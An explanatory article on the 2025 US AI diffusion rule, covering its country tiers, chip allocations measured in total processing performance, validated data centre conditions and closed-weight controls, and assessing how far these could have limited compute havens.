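# Country tiers in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule as a tool against compute havens

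## Compute havens and the control of chip exports before 2025

The AI diffusion rule was a United States regulation that limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips most countries could receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, published it on 15 January 2025 to expand existing chip controls. The rule divided countries into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, a small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, remained shut out, and all other countries, the largest group, received a quota. Data centre operators could exceed the quota if they accepted security and reporting conditions, and a host government could improve its country's terms by making commitments to the US government. In May 2025, BIS announced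 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

Chip controls before the rule had aimed mainly at China. The diffusion rule also made supply to friendly and neutral countries depend, in part, on what happened to the chips after they arrived. This made it relevant to compute havens, a problem that AI governance researchers had been working on since at least 2023. A compute haven is a jurisdiction that hosts a lot of computing power ("compute") for AI but supervises its use weakly. A commentary in Lawfare compares compute havens to offshore finance. It argues that AI rules differ from place to place and change quickly, that lawyers and consultants will look for the gaps, and that enough operators, though not all, will probably use them to undermine the stricter regimes.

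A government can supervise chip security without supervising AI safety, and vice versa. Supervising chip security means knowing where the chips are and who uses them, so that they do not serve a customer the exporting country has barred. Supervising AI safety means checking whether a model trained on those chips could do serious harm and whether its developer has tested for that.

In mid-2025, Malaysia did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled items under its Strategic Trade Act 2010, and local operators could in principle rent computing capacity to almost any client, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Chinese firms that could not buy the best US chips carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysia and rented servers there instead.

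A developer that can buy chips at home might still train abroad if its own government requires a licence, safety tests or outside audits before a large training run. Training needs thousands of chips in one place, but it produces a file of weights, the numbers that encode the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. A developer could therefore train in a country without such requirements, then bring the file home or serve customers over the internet. The home regulator could still regulate how people use the model, but it would have to find the copies first, and by then someone might have leaked or stolen the weights.

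It is much less clear how often this would happen. Much of the testimony comes from companies with an interest in lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and treats it as part of a mistaken case for giving up safety rules. Sastry and colleagues list "regulatory flight" among their open research questions, though they suggest that some customers may prefer the compute providers least able to monitor them.

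A developer may also gain little by moving a training run abroad without moving its headquarters, because a government can regulate a company under its jurisdiction wherever the company's machines are. Havens are therefore most useful to developers that have weak ties to the regulating states or cannot lawfully buy chips at all. The Chinese firms in Malaysia were in the second group. They were getting around a hardware embargo, so their case is not evidence that safety law drives developers abroad.

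Host governments also have motives to relax their rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns of a race to the bottom in which states do so to give their own firms an edge. Strict regulation in one country would then protect its citizens only partly, since a dangerous model trained elsewhere could still reach them.

### Why chips are the proposed lever

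A state worried about compute havens needs a way to influence what happens abroad. Data and algorithms give it little leverage because people can copy them easily. A chip is a physical object whose capacity can't be used by anyone else while one user's job occupies it, and whoever holds the chip can cut off a customer's access.

Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide. They give the example of 20,000 H100s, the standard Nvidia chips for AI training in 2023. The chips and their servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, before cooling and networking. They put an H100's performance at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, assume that a real training run achieves 30 per cent of that, and cite an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. These figures imply that the cluster would need about 39 days to repeat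 GPT-4's training. A haven that mattered in 2023 therefore needed, at a minimum, roughly one large building with a high-capacity power connection.

The supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Controls on these chips would leave ordinary computing alone, since the paper estimates that data centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

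The same paper also describes the limits of this approach. A regulator who knows that a data centre exists still doesn't know what its customers run on it, and most AI development takes place on rented machines. Each year, better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A cap on chips can therefore delay a country's access to a particular capability but not prevent it permanently, and it constrains work at the frontier more than attempts to catch up. If developers learn to split one training run across several sites, the size of a data centre will also become a less reliable signal.

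A supplier's control over chips can determine how much computing power a country accumulates, but it doesn't reveal how that power is used. The operator or the host government has to check this on site, so the proposals of 2023 and 2024 tied the supply of chips to regulation by the receiving state.

### Proposals to make chips conditional on regulation

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave oversight of individual firms to national regulators. They modeled it on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. To be certified, a state would have to write minimum AI safety standards into its law and show that it could enforce them.

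One version of those standards would require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 data centre chips. Data centre operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed AI firms, and report customers who were training frontier models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. At the 30 per cent rate above, 1,000 H100s take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the data centre threshold is close to the size of the smallest site that could train a covered model in a month or so. Because a firm could stay below that threshold by spreading a run over several smaller sites, the authors suggested that regulators take account of how chips are grouped and connected.

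An uncertified state would first lose customers, because participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places. Participating states could also choose to withhold chips, making certification necessary but not sufficient for receiving AI hardware. They could adopt a "no undercut" policy, like those in existing export control groups, so that a buyer refused by one supplier country could not turn to another. The organisation could make both the import ban and the chip export ban a condition of certification, so that enforcement would happen by default and states would have to organise to avoid it.

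An excluded state could comply, and a poor one could ask the organisation to monitor its firms. An excluded state could also stay outside, sell AI services at home and to other outsiders, and keep using the chips it already had. Against a determined haven, the import ban looks weaker than the optional chip controls, which the scheme would probably have to rely on most. Customs officers can inspect an aircraft, but they would find little in a model to show where its developer trained it, and Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development.

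Their evidence that such regimes work comes from other industries. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This is good evidence that market pressure can get rules adopted, but it does not establish whether money laundering fell. The task force assesses effectiveness separately from adoption. The proposal also depends on a few large markets, and the authors concede that if one of them left, others might follow.

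A year later, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) gave hardware a central role. The title alludes to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology under safeguards. Under its proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a club open to most states willing to accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits with states that would otherwise gain little, and work together to keep non-members from obtaining high-risk systems.

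Under O'Keefe's proposal, which does not use certificates, a central intergovernmental body would issue standards negotiated by its members, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A state that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe would also extend the export controls to large amounts of rented cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. This matters for havens because an expelled state could still rent computing power if only hardware were banned.

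Benefit-sharing gives a potential haven something to lose, but O'Keefe points out that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Trager and colleagues' plan has a similar weakness, because refusing to supply new chips doesn't affect those already installed. An expelled state could also look for another supplier. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, but China is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, O'Keefe writes, the arrangement "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". Member governments may also be lenient with national champions whose AI they want for their own security.

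No group of states set up either scheme. The existing means of withholding chips in 2024 was US export control law, which Congress and BIS had written for other purposes. Allies cooperated on parts of it.

### Licences, Country Groups and total processing performance

Under US law a licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Each sensitive item has a number on the Commerce Control List; the most advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. A licence may be needed for exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users inside a single country.

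A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets stated conditions. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists only three exceptions to the 2022 chip controls on China (RPL, GOV and TSU), which cover such things as replacement parts, government use and basic software updates.

If no exception applies, officials judge the licence application against a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial puts the burden on the applicant, who usually fails.

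US export controls sort destinations into lists called Country Groups. Group A contains partners in export control arrangements, and Group D contains countries of concern, with a column for each type of concern. Column D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can appear in several columns.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so US export controls would matter little for AI if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to items made abroad if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories rely on American tools and design software, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to the Gulf may need a US licence even if it never passes through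 the United States.

The regulations also need a measure of how powerful a chip is. They use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each of these operations consists of a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers normally count the two separately, so TPP equals their figure for trillions of operations per second times the bit length. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

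Under the regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment. The caps of January 2025 used TPP totals of this kind. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier has a total of about 317 million TPP. Dividing a total by 15,832 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are easier to picture.

### Chip controls from October 2022 to September 2024

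The first broad controls on AI chips mainly targeted China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages that October, cited China's use of advanced computing to modernise its military. It required licences for advanced chips going to China, and for a wider set of items going to supercomputers there. A chip fell under the control if its speed times bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

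In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical paragraphs of entry 3A090 with simpler ones. The entry now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever the speed of its links. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Some smaller chips were also covered if their performance per unit of area was high enough.

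The older licence requirement also expanded to more countries. According to a later notice in the Federal Register (2025), it covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country needed a licence wherever they took delivery, a precaution against Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries. BIS applied a presumption of denial to those companies and to arms-embargoed destinations, and a presumption of approval to other buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries.

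There were few controls beyond those lists. A local company in Malaysia, India or Brazil could order any number of H100s without a licence. Where buyers did need a licence, BIS considered each application separately, and no rule capped the total a country could accumulate. None of the published rules made supply depend on how the host government supervised AI safety. A country could therefore become a compute haven in the full sense of the term through lawful shipments alone.

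BIS opened its validated end user (VEU) programme to data centres on 30 September 2024. A validated end user is a customer whom the US government has vetted in advance. According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data centre outside the D:5 countries could apply, and once it was on the list, suppliers could send it the approved items at the approved address without individual licences. A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would decide on applications, considering matters such as the applicant's end customers and compliance plans. The stated aim, in BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), was high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, which are chip security conditions that the operator had to meet.

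The programme offered relief from a licence requirement, so it was useful only to operators in countries that faced one. An operator in the Gulf might accept inspections and reporting in exchange for faster deliveries, but one in Malaysia had no reason to apply because it could already buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it.

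## January 2025: country tiers and chip allocations

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted the shipments that BIS thought least likely to be diverted. Earlier chip controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of a few countries. BIS now also wanted to influence where anyone could build a cluster large enough to train the most advanced models.

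The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. BIS dropped it shortly before that date, so exporters never had to comply with its new limits.

### The path of a single shipment

A server maker in Taiwan that received an order for machines full of H100s would first check whether the chip fell under the worldwide licence requirement. That requirement kept the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP, which an H100 easily exceeds. Weaker data centre chips stayed under the older requirement, which applied only to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Graphics cards not designed or marketed for data centres could still go to most of the world without an individual licence.

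BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule from the listed Country Groups to all destinations, so the server maker could not avoid the requirement by shipping directly from Taiwan to Chile.

BIS would then check which country the chips were going to and which countries the buyer and its ultimate parent company were headquartered in. If any of these was Macau or a D:5 country, BIS would apply a presumption of denial, as it had before. The D:5 countries included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the adversaries named in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

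If all of them were among the 18 allies and the United States, the seller could ship any quantity without applying for a licence, under a new exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The buyer had to sign a certificate once, promising not to pass the chips to companies based outside those 19 places without permission from BIS, and not to rent such companies the computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

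One exception covered small orders by middle-tier buyers, and another covered chips that a private company would develop, assemble or store before they went on to a final customer. A data centre operator could also apply to become a validated end user. Otherwise the seller needed an ordinary licence, which counted towards the country's allocation. BIS would apply a presumption of approval until the licences for that country added up to 790 million TPP, and a "policy of denial" after that. The policy of denial was formally harsher than the presumption of denial applied to China, which an applicant could try to overcome, but middle-tier buyers could still use the exceptions or validated end user status.

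The change was greatest for countries that had not needed licences before. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam already needed them, and their applications still had a presumption of approval, but now only up to a limit.

### Why headquarters counted as well as location

A rule based on location alone would have been easy to get around. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. A Chinese firm's German subsidiary operates under German law but still answers to its parent. BIS had required licences for such subsidiaries in October 2023, and the diffusion rule extended this approach to companies from middle-tier countries, so an Indian company's data centre in Germany, for example, could not use the exception for allies.

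Considering only where a company is headquartered would not have been enough, because an American company's data centre in a badly policed country still contains chips that someone could steal. BIS wrote that sending chips or models to any foreign destination adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country, and that the risk varies by destination.

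The two tests could conflict. For the Indian company's site in Germany, the licence review provisions offered a presumption of approval without a cap, because Germany was in the top tier, but also a capped presumption, because the company was not from the top tier. The same conflict arose for an American company building in India without validated status, because the company was from the top tier but India was not. The provisions gave no order of priority. However, BIS planned to count chips by destination country, which suggests that the American site would have used part of India's allocation.

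The headquarters test also covered only ownership, so a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent passed even if it meant to rent every chip to Chinese developers. BIS addressed rental mainly for the largest models. In new guidance, it told cloud providers to treat a request to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a red flag if the customer was from outside the top tier, because the customer might well take the weights abroad. Renting out chips to train smaller models, as Malaysian operators did in 2025, would have remained largely unrestricted.

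### How BIS chose the top tier

Twelve of the 18 allies were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS listed all 18, together with the United States, in a supplement to the regulations. It defined the middle tier by exclusion, as every place that was neither in that supplement nor in D:5, apart from Macau. Digital Policy Alert counts about 120 countries with capped exports.

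The preamble gives two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. Six pages later, in the discussion of model weights, BIS restated the criteria for the same list of countries. There it described the ecosystem as one in which firms would use AI in ways that "may have significant economic benefits", and did not mention shared security interests.

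The diversion criterion concerns chip security, and the ecosystem criterion concerns strategic alignment or, in its later wording, what a country's economy could do with AI. Neither covers how a government supervises AI development on its territory. BIS published no scores or country assessments, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the criteria. The rule also had no procedure for a middle-tier country to apply to move up.

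The top tier did not closely match formal US alliances. Only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, were in it, while others, such as Poland, were in the middle tier. The top tier also included Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States. "Allies" is therefore a loose name for the group, though all its members were friendly to Washington.

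An AI safety law was neither necessary nor sufficient for a place in the top tier. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and applies in all 27 member states, but BIS put only ten of them in the top tier, including Germany but not Poland. The United States itself had no federal statute requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before or after a large training run.

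EU members also share one regulation on exports of sensitive goods, but national authorities enforce it. Differences in enforcement could justify dividing the EU as BIS did, but BIS offered no evidence of such differences.

Safety was part of the agency's reasoning. In the rule's preamble, BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also argued that if the largest clusters and most advanced models spread in stages, there would be time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. This argument for delay applied regardless of the laws in the countries that had to wait, so it gave middle-tier governments no reason to regulate their developers. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues had proposed in 2023 would have made minimum safety standards in national law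 a condition of entry.

### The country allocation and its exclusions

Each middle-tier country was allocated a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the TPP of an H100 used up twice as much of the allocation, so a country could not get more computing power by ordering newer models. A host government could raise the total to as much as double, about 99,800 H100-equivalents, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. No governments were listed as having done so when the rule came out.

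India and Malta had the same allocation. Relative to demand, a uniform limit is tightest for large countries, where many universities and companies compete for chips, and loosest for small states, the places most like the offshore financial centres that compute havens resemble. An allocation of 49,900 H100s would need more than 60 megawatts before cooling and networking, based on the power figures Sastry and colleagues give for 20,000 H100s. Many small countries could supply that much power to a single site.

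The allocation also left out a good deal of the computing power that a country might hold or use:

| Chips | Did they count towards the allocation? |
|---|---|
| Chips under individual licences from 2025 | Yes |
| Chips delivered before 2025 | No |
| Small orders under the licence exception | No, because BIS counted only licensed chips |
| Chips of validated data centre operators | No; separate ceilings applied |
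| Chips in factories or warehouses on their way to a final customer | No, if they came under the manufacturing exception |
| Chips that broke, went missing, moved elsewhere or changed owner | No longer, according to the preamble |
| Chips in another country, rented over a network | No |

Leaving older chips out of the country caps helped countries that had bought early. A country with 30,000 H100s at the end of 2024 could have reached about 80,000 through ordinary licences, without any commitment by its government. The rule also let countries replace chips reported lost, which was odd for a rule against diversion, because once the owner of a smuggled chip had reported it lost, the country would have had room to import another.

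The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to track use of the allocations by adding up the total processing performance on the licences it granted, and to publish the totals on its website. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, and a licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Both conditions would have made it harder to reserve part of an allocation and leave it unused. The host government had no formal role in deciding which of its companies received the chips.

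The cap limited the computing power in any one country more than it limited the total. If 120 countries had each used their full allocation, together they would have held about 6 million H100-equivalents. A developer able to split a training run between countries could have drawn on several allocations.

The small-order exception allowed a buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a licence. The exception covered direct sales only, not sales through distributors or transfers within a country. The buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, also required advance notice.

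BIS described such quantities as well below what the most advanced models need, which is right for a single year's order. If each chip sustained 40 per cent of its peak speed, 1,700 H100s would take about 4.7 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they could repeat the training of GPT-4 in a little under a year, if that training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimate cited by Sastry and colleagues.

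The rule also set no limit on the number of buyers. Ten companies that each bought the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together have had about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's whole allocation. BIS counted all purchases by one ultimate parent together, so a company could not multiply its limit by setting up subsidiaries. But ten companies with different owners could still have rented their chips to the same developer, although connecting ten separate sites for one training run is much harder than using a single cluster.

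### The control on closed model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can instantly copy them anywhere, so BIS also controlled the weights themselves. The control covered closed models, those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not set a lower threshold because models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world, and foreign developers could also supply them.

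Companies from the top tier could receive controlled weights without a licence and store them anywhere outside D:5 and Macau if the facility met security conditions. Other companies needed a licence, with a presumption that BIS would deny it. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. A Malaysian company that trained such a model at home would therefore have needed a US licence to send the weights to Indonesia. It could still have let Indonesian customers use the model over the internet, since BIS put no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces.

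The rule exempted published model weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open model, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. The threshold for controlling closed models would have risen as open models improved.

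These exemptions make sense if the aim is to prevent theft. They do much less against compute havens, because a developer in a weakly supervised country could have escaped the control on its most dangerous model by publishing the weights.

### What a full allocation could train

BIS wrote that the allocation would let middle-tier users develop any model "short of the frontier", meaning any but the most advanced. To see how far it would have gone, suppose that one developer receives an entire allocation as 49,900 H100s, connects them in a single cluster and trains one model for 90 days without a break. Assume also that each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and that the run achieves 40 per cent of it:

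49,900 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.97 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

1.97 × 10¹⁹ × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The model would cross the rule's own 10²⁶ threshold after about 59 days.

The result does not depend heavily on the assumption of 40 per cent utilisation. At the 30 per cent that Sastry and colleagues assume, the run crosses the threshold after about 78 days. Using 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 runs twice as fast, could shorten the run considerably. The assumption that one developer gets every chip is less realistic, because other companies, universities and public bodies would have wanted some. But about 32,500 H100s, roughly two-thirds of the allocation, would have been enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

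Such a run could have been lawful for a company that bought its chips under an ordinary licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbade validated operators to train a model above the threshold outside the top tier without permission, "in whole or in part", which would have covered a site that did only a share of the work. But this ban was a condition of validated status, which such a company did not have. BIS could have written a similar condition into the licence. Without one, a developer could still have trained the model, kept the weights at home to comply with the control on where they could go, and sold access over the internet.

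A run of this size would have been close to the frontier in early 2025 but probably not by 2027, because BIS expected leading developers to build much larger clusters. BIS set a separate ceiling for each company with national validated status, which rose to 5.06 billion TPP per country in 2027. It described these ceilings as about a year behind what the most advanced models would require. The country allocation was less than a sixth of the 2027 ceiling. On BIS's forecasts, countries that relied on ordinary licences would therefore have fallen further behind each year.

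That matters if the purpose is to preserve an American lead. It is less reassuring if the worry is dangerous models in places that supervise them weakly, because a dangerous model stays dangerous even when someone else trains a larger one. BIS reported a view among government experts that models trained on 10²⁶ operations would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. The cap still allowed a middle-tier country to train a model with that much computation.

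If BIS had enforced the cap, it would have prevented a build-up of several hundred thousand advanced chips in one middle-tier country through ordinary purchases, which was lawful in much of the world in 2024. An operator planning a build-up that large would have had to seek validated status and accept its conditions. BIS would also have known where the licensed chips were going. A developer with 49,900 H100s would have had to divide them between training new models and running existing ones for customers, which would have slowed work in a haven used for both.

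The cap did not apply to top-tier countries, so it could not have stopped one of them from becoming a haven. A government there could have supervised AI development as loosely as it liked without losing access to chips, and developers from any of the 19 places in the tier could have trained models there on as many chips as they could buy. An American company that wanted to avoid a future safety law at home could have gone to any of the other 18, although operators with universal validated status had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

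## January 2025: conditions on data centre operators and host governments

An operator that wanted more chips in a middle-tier country than ordinary licences allowed had to become a validated end user (VEU). BIS had opened the VEU programme to data centres in autumn 2024, but operators in countries such as Malaysia had no reason to apply until the new rule required licences worldwide. The rule also split the programme into two routes.

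BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that universal status (UVEU) let a company from the United States or one of the 18 allies build data centres around the world on a single authorisation. National status (NVEU) was open to companies from anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but required a separate authorisation for each country where a company wanted to build.

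### How an operator gained and lost approval

The owner of the chips applied for validated status, and if a different company operated them, that company needed the status too. Data centres often involve several firms, with one owning the building, another guarding it and a third running the network. An owner that could not vouch that every condition was met had to tell BIS which other firms were involved and obtain written commitments from them.

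The application covered the company's dealings with the governments and armed forces of D:5 countries and Macau, its plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of its supply chain, and its export control training. Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country.

As in 2024, a committee of four departments decided on operators' applications. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee had to approve an operator unanimously but could remove one by majority vote.

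BIS aimed to decide complete applications from universal applicants within 30 days, and it gave up the right to attach conditions to the original approval beyond those in a new annex, Supplement No. 10. It set no such target for national applicants and could add requirements to suit the risks of the country. An operator refused under either route could still apply for ordinary licences and compete for a share of the country's allocation.

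Neither kind of approval had an expiry date, whereas an ordinary chip licence would generally last a year. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called universal status "global and enduring". A universal operator still had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS could respond to a planned move by requiring a licence or adding conditions for that country.

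An operator that broke the conditions risked losing its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could also refuse it licences. Refusing to cooperate with an audit was enough to put that status at risk. An operator that had done nothing wrong could also lose its status if the host government's arrangement with the United States ended.

### How much each operator could build

The Bureau of Industry and Security limited where universal operators could locate their advanced computing power. Of the total owned by an operator, its parents and its subsidiaries, no more than 25 per cent could be outside the top tier of countries, and no more than 7 per cent could be in any single country outside that tier. An operator headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of the total there.

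An American company that owned one million H100-equivalents could place up to 250,000 of them in the middle tier, but only 70,000 in any one country there, so it would need at least four countries to use the full quarter. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. The limits would rise with the company's total, so once it had reached 7 per cent in Malaysia, it would have to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each further chip there.

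The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) notes that the export regulations had never before contained such a requirement about where a company keeps its computing power. The limits served the aim of keeping frontier training in the United States. They guarded less directly against compute havens, because they restricted the share of its own chips that each company could put in one place, not the total that several companies could put there.

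Each national operator had a ceiling on the cumulative computing power it could install in each country under the authorisation. The ceiling started at 633 million TPP, about 40,000 H100-equivalents, in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by about 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter until early 2026, then by about 50,000 a quarter, and reached 5.064 billion TPP, about 320,000 H100-equivalents, at the start of 2027. BIS gave no figures for later years, so a national operator had permanent status but no assurance that it could keep growing.

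A universal operator would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide for 7 per cent of them to match the 2027 national ceiling. It is less clear whether the operator could have avoided the 7 per cent limit by switching to national status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes national status as meant for companies that could not obtain universal status. But BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that companies from all destinations except Macau and D:5 could apply for national status, "with certain limitations".

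### What Supplement No. 10 required

The conditions in Supplement No. 10 applied to both routes, with a few exceptions. The company had to show that it had met security standards, complied with US export law and respected human rights in the past, or present a credible plan to do so. It could have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence customers as US export law defines them.

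BIS based the ownership checks partly on the rules for American defence contractors. It would look for any way people or governments in D:5 countries or Macau could influence an operator, including through its managers, finances or debts. Operators had to report shareholdings and loans from those places, except very small stakes in companies listed on a top-tier stock exchange.

They also had to stop depending on advanced chips and advanced networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. An operator in the Gulf could not have used Nvidia chips in one hall and Huawei's in the next while keeping its validated status. Gibson Dunn expected such requirements to draw middle-tier countries towards American technology over time, and the research firm Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that this was one of the rule's purposes. In its view, the United States wanted emerging AI hubs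 to depend on American infrastructure and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

BIS used FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, as its standard for site security. An assessor accredited by that programme had to certify the data centre each year. Server rooms could not have windows. Sites needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. Operators also had to detect tampering with the hardware, have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and vet staff who could enter unescorted.

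Companies could promise to meet the main security standards, which covered site security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting, by 15 January 2026 instead of meeting them immediately. A national operator could therefore have installed up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 in a data centre that did not yet meet FedRAMP High.

Each operator had to report its chips to BIS twice a year, facility by facility, including any that were lost, damaged, resold or moved. It had to keep its records for five years and let BIS inspect them, including on site. National operators also had to list their current customers in these reports. Universal operators did not, although their 7 per cent could amount to hundreds of thousands of chips and most such operators would presumably be large cloud companies with many tenants.

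BIS suggested that national applicants could use the response times of nearby secure servers to show that chips had not moved. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose response reaches the server within two milliseconds of the server's request is at most 200 kilometres away. A slow response is inconclusive because the network may be busy, and the test works only if the response really comes from the chip in question. A fast response to a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, would rule out a move to China but not to nearby Singapore. BIS asked only for an overview of the applicant's ability to verify location and did not require regular results.

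These conditions would have been hard for a smuggler to evade. Missing chips could show up in the half-yearly count, the annual assessment or an inspection, and concealing them from all three would take the cooperation of several people. But these checks would not reveal who was using a chip that stayed in its rack. BIS relied on other conditions to control use.

### The ban on training controlled models

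The main restriction on use was the ban on training closed models above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, "in whole or in part", outside the top tier without BIS's authorisation. A validated operator also could not rent computing power to a customer from outside the top tier for such training, wherever the chips were. The ban extended to the operator's parents and subsidiaries.

At the 2027 ceiling, a national operator would have had more than enough hardware to train a controlled model, and only its promise to BIS not to train one would have prevented it. If 320,000 H100s each sustained 40 per cent of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine days and nearly ten times as many in 90 days.

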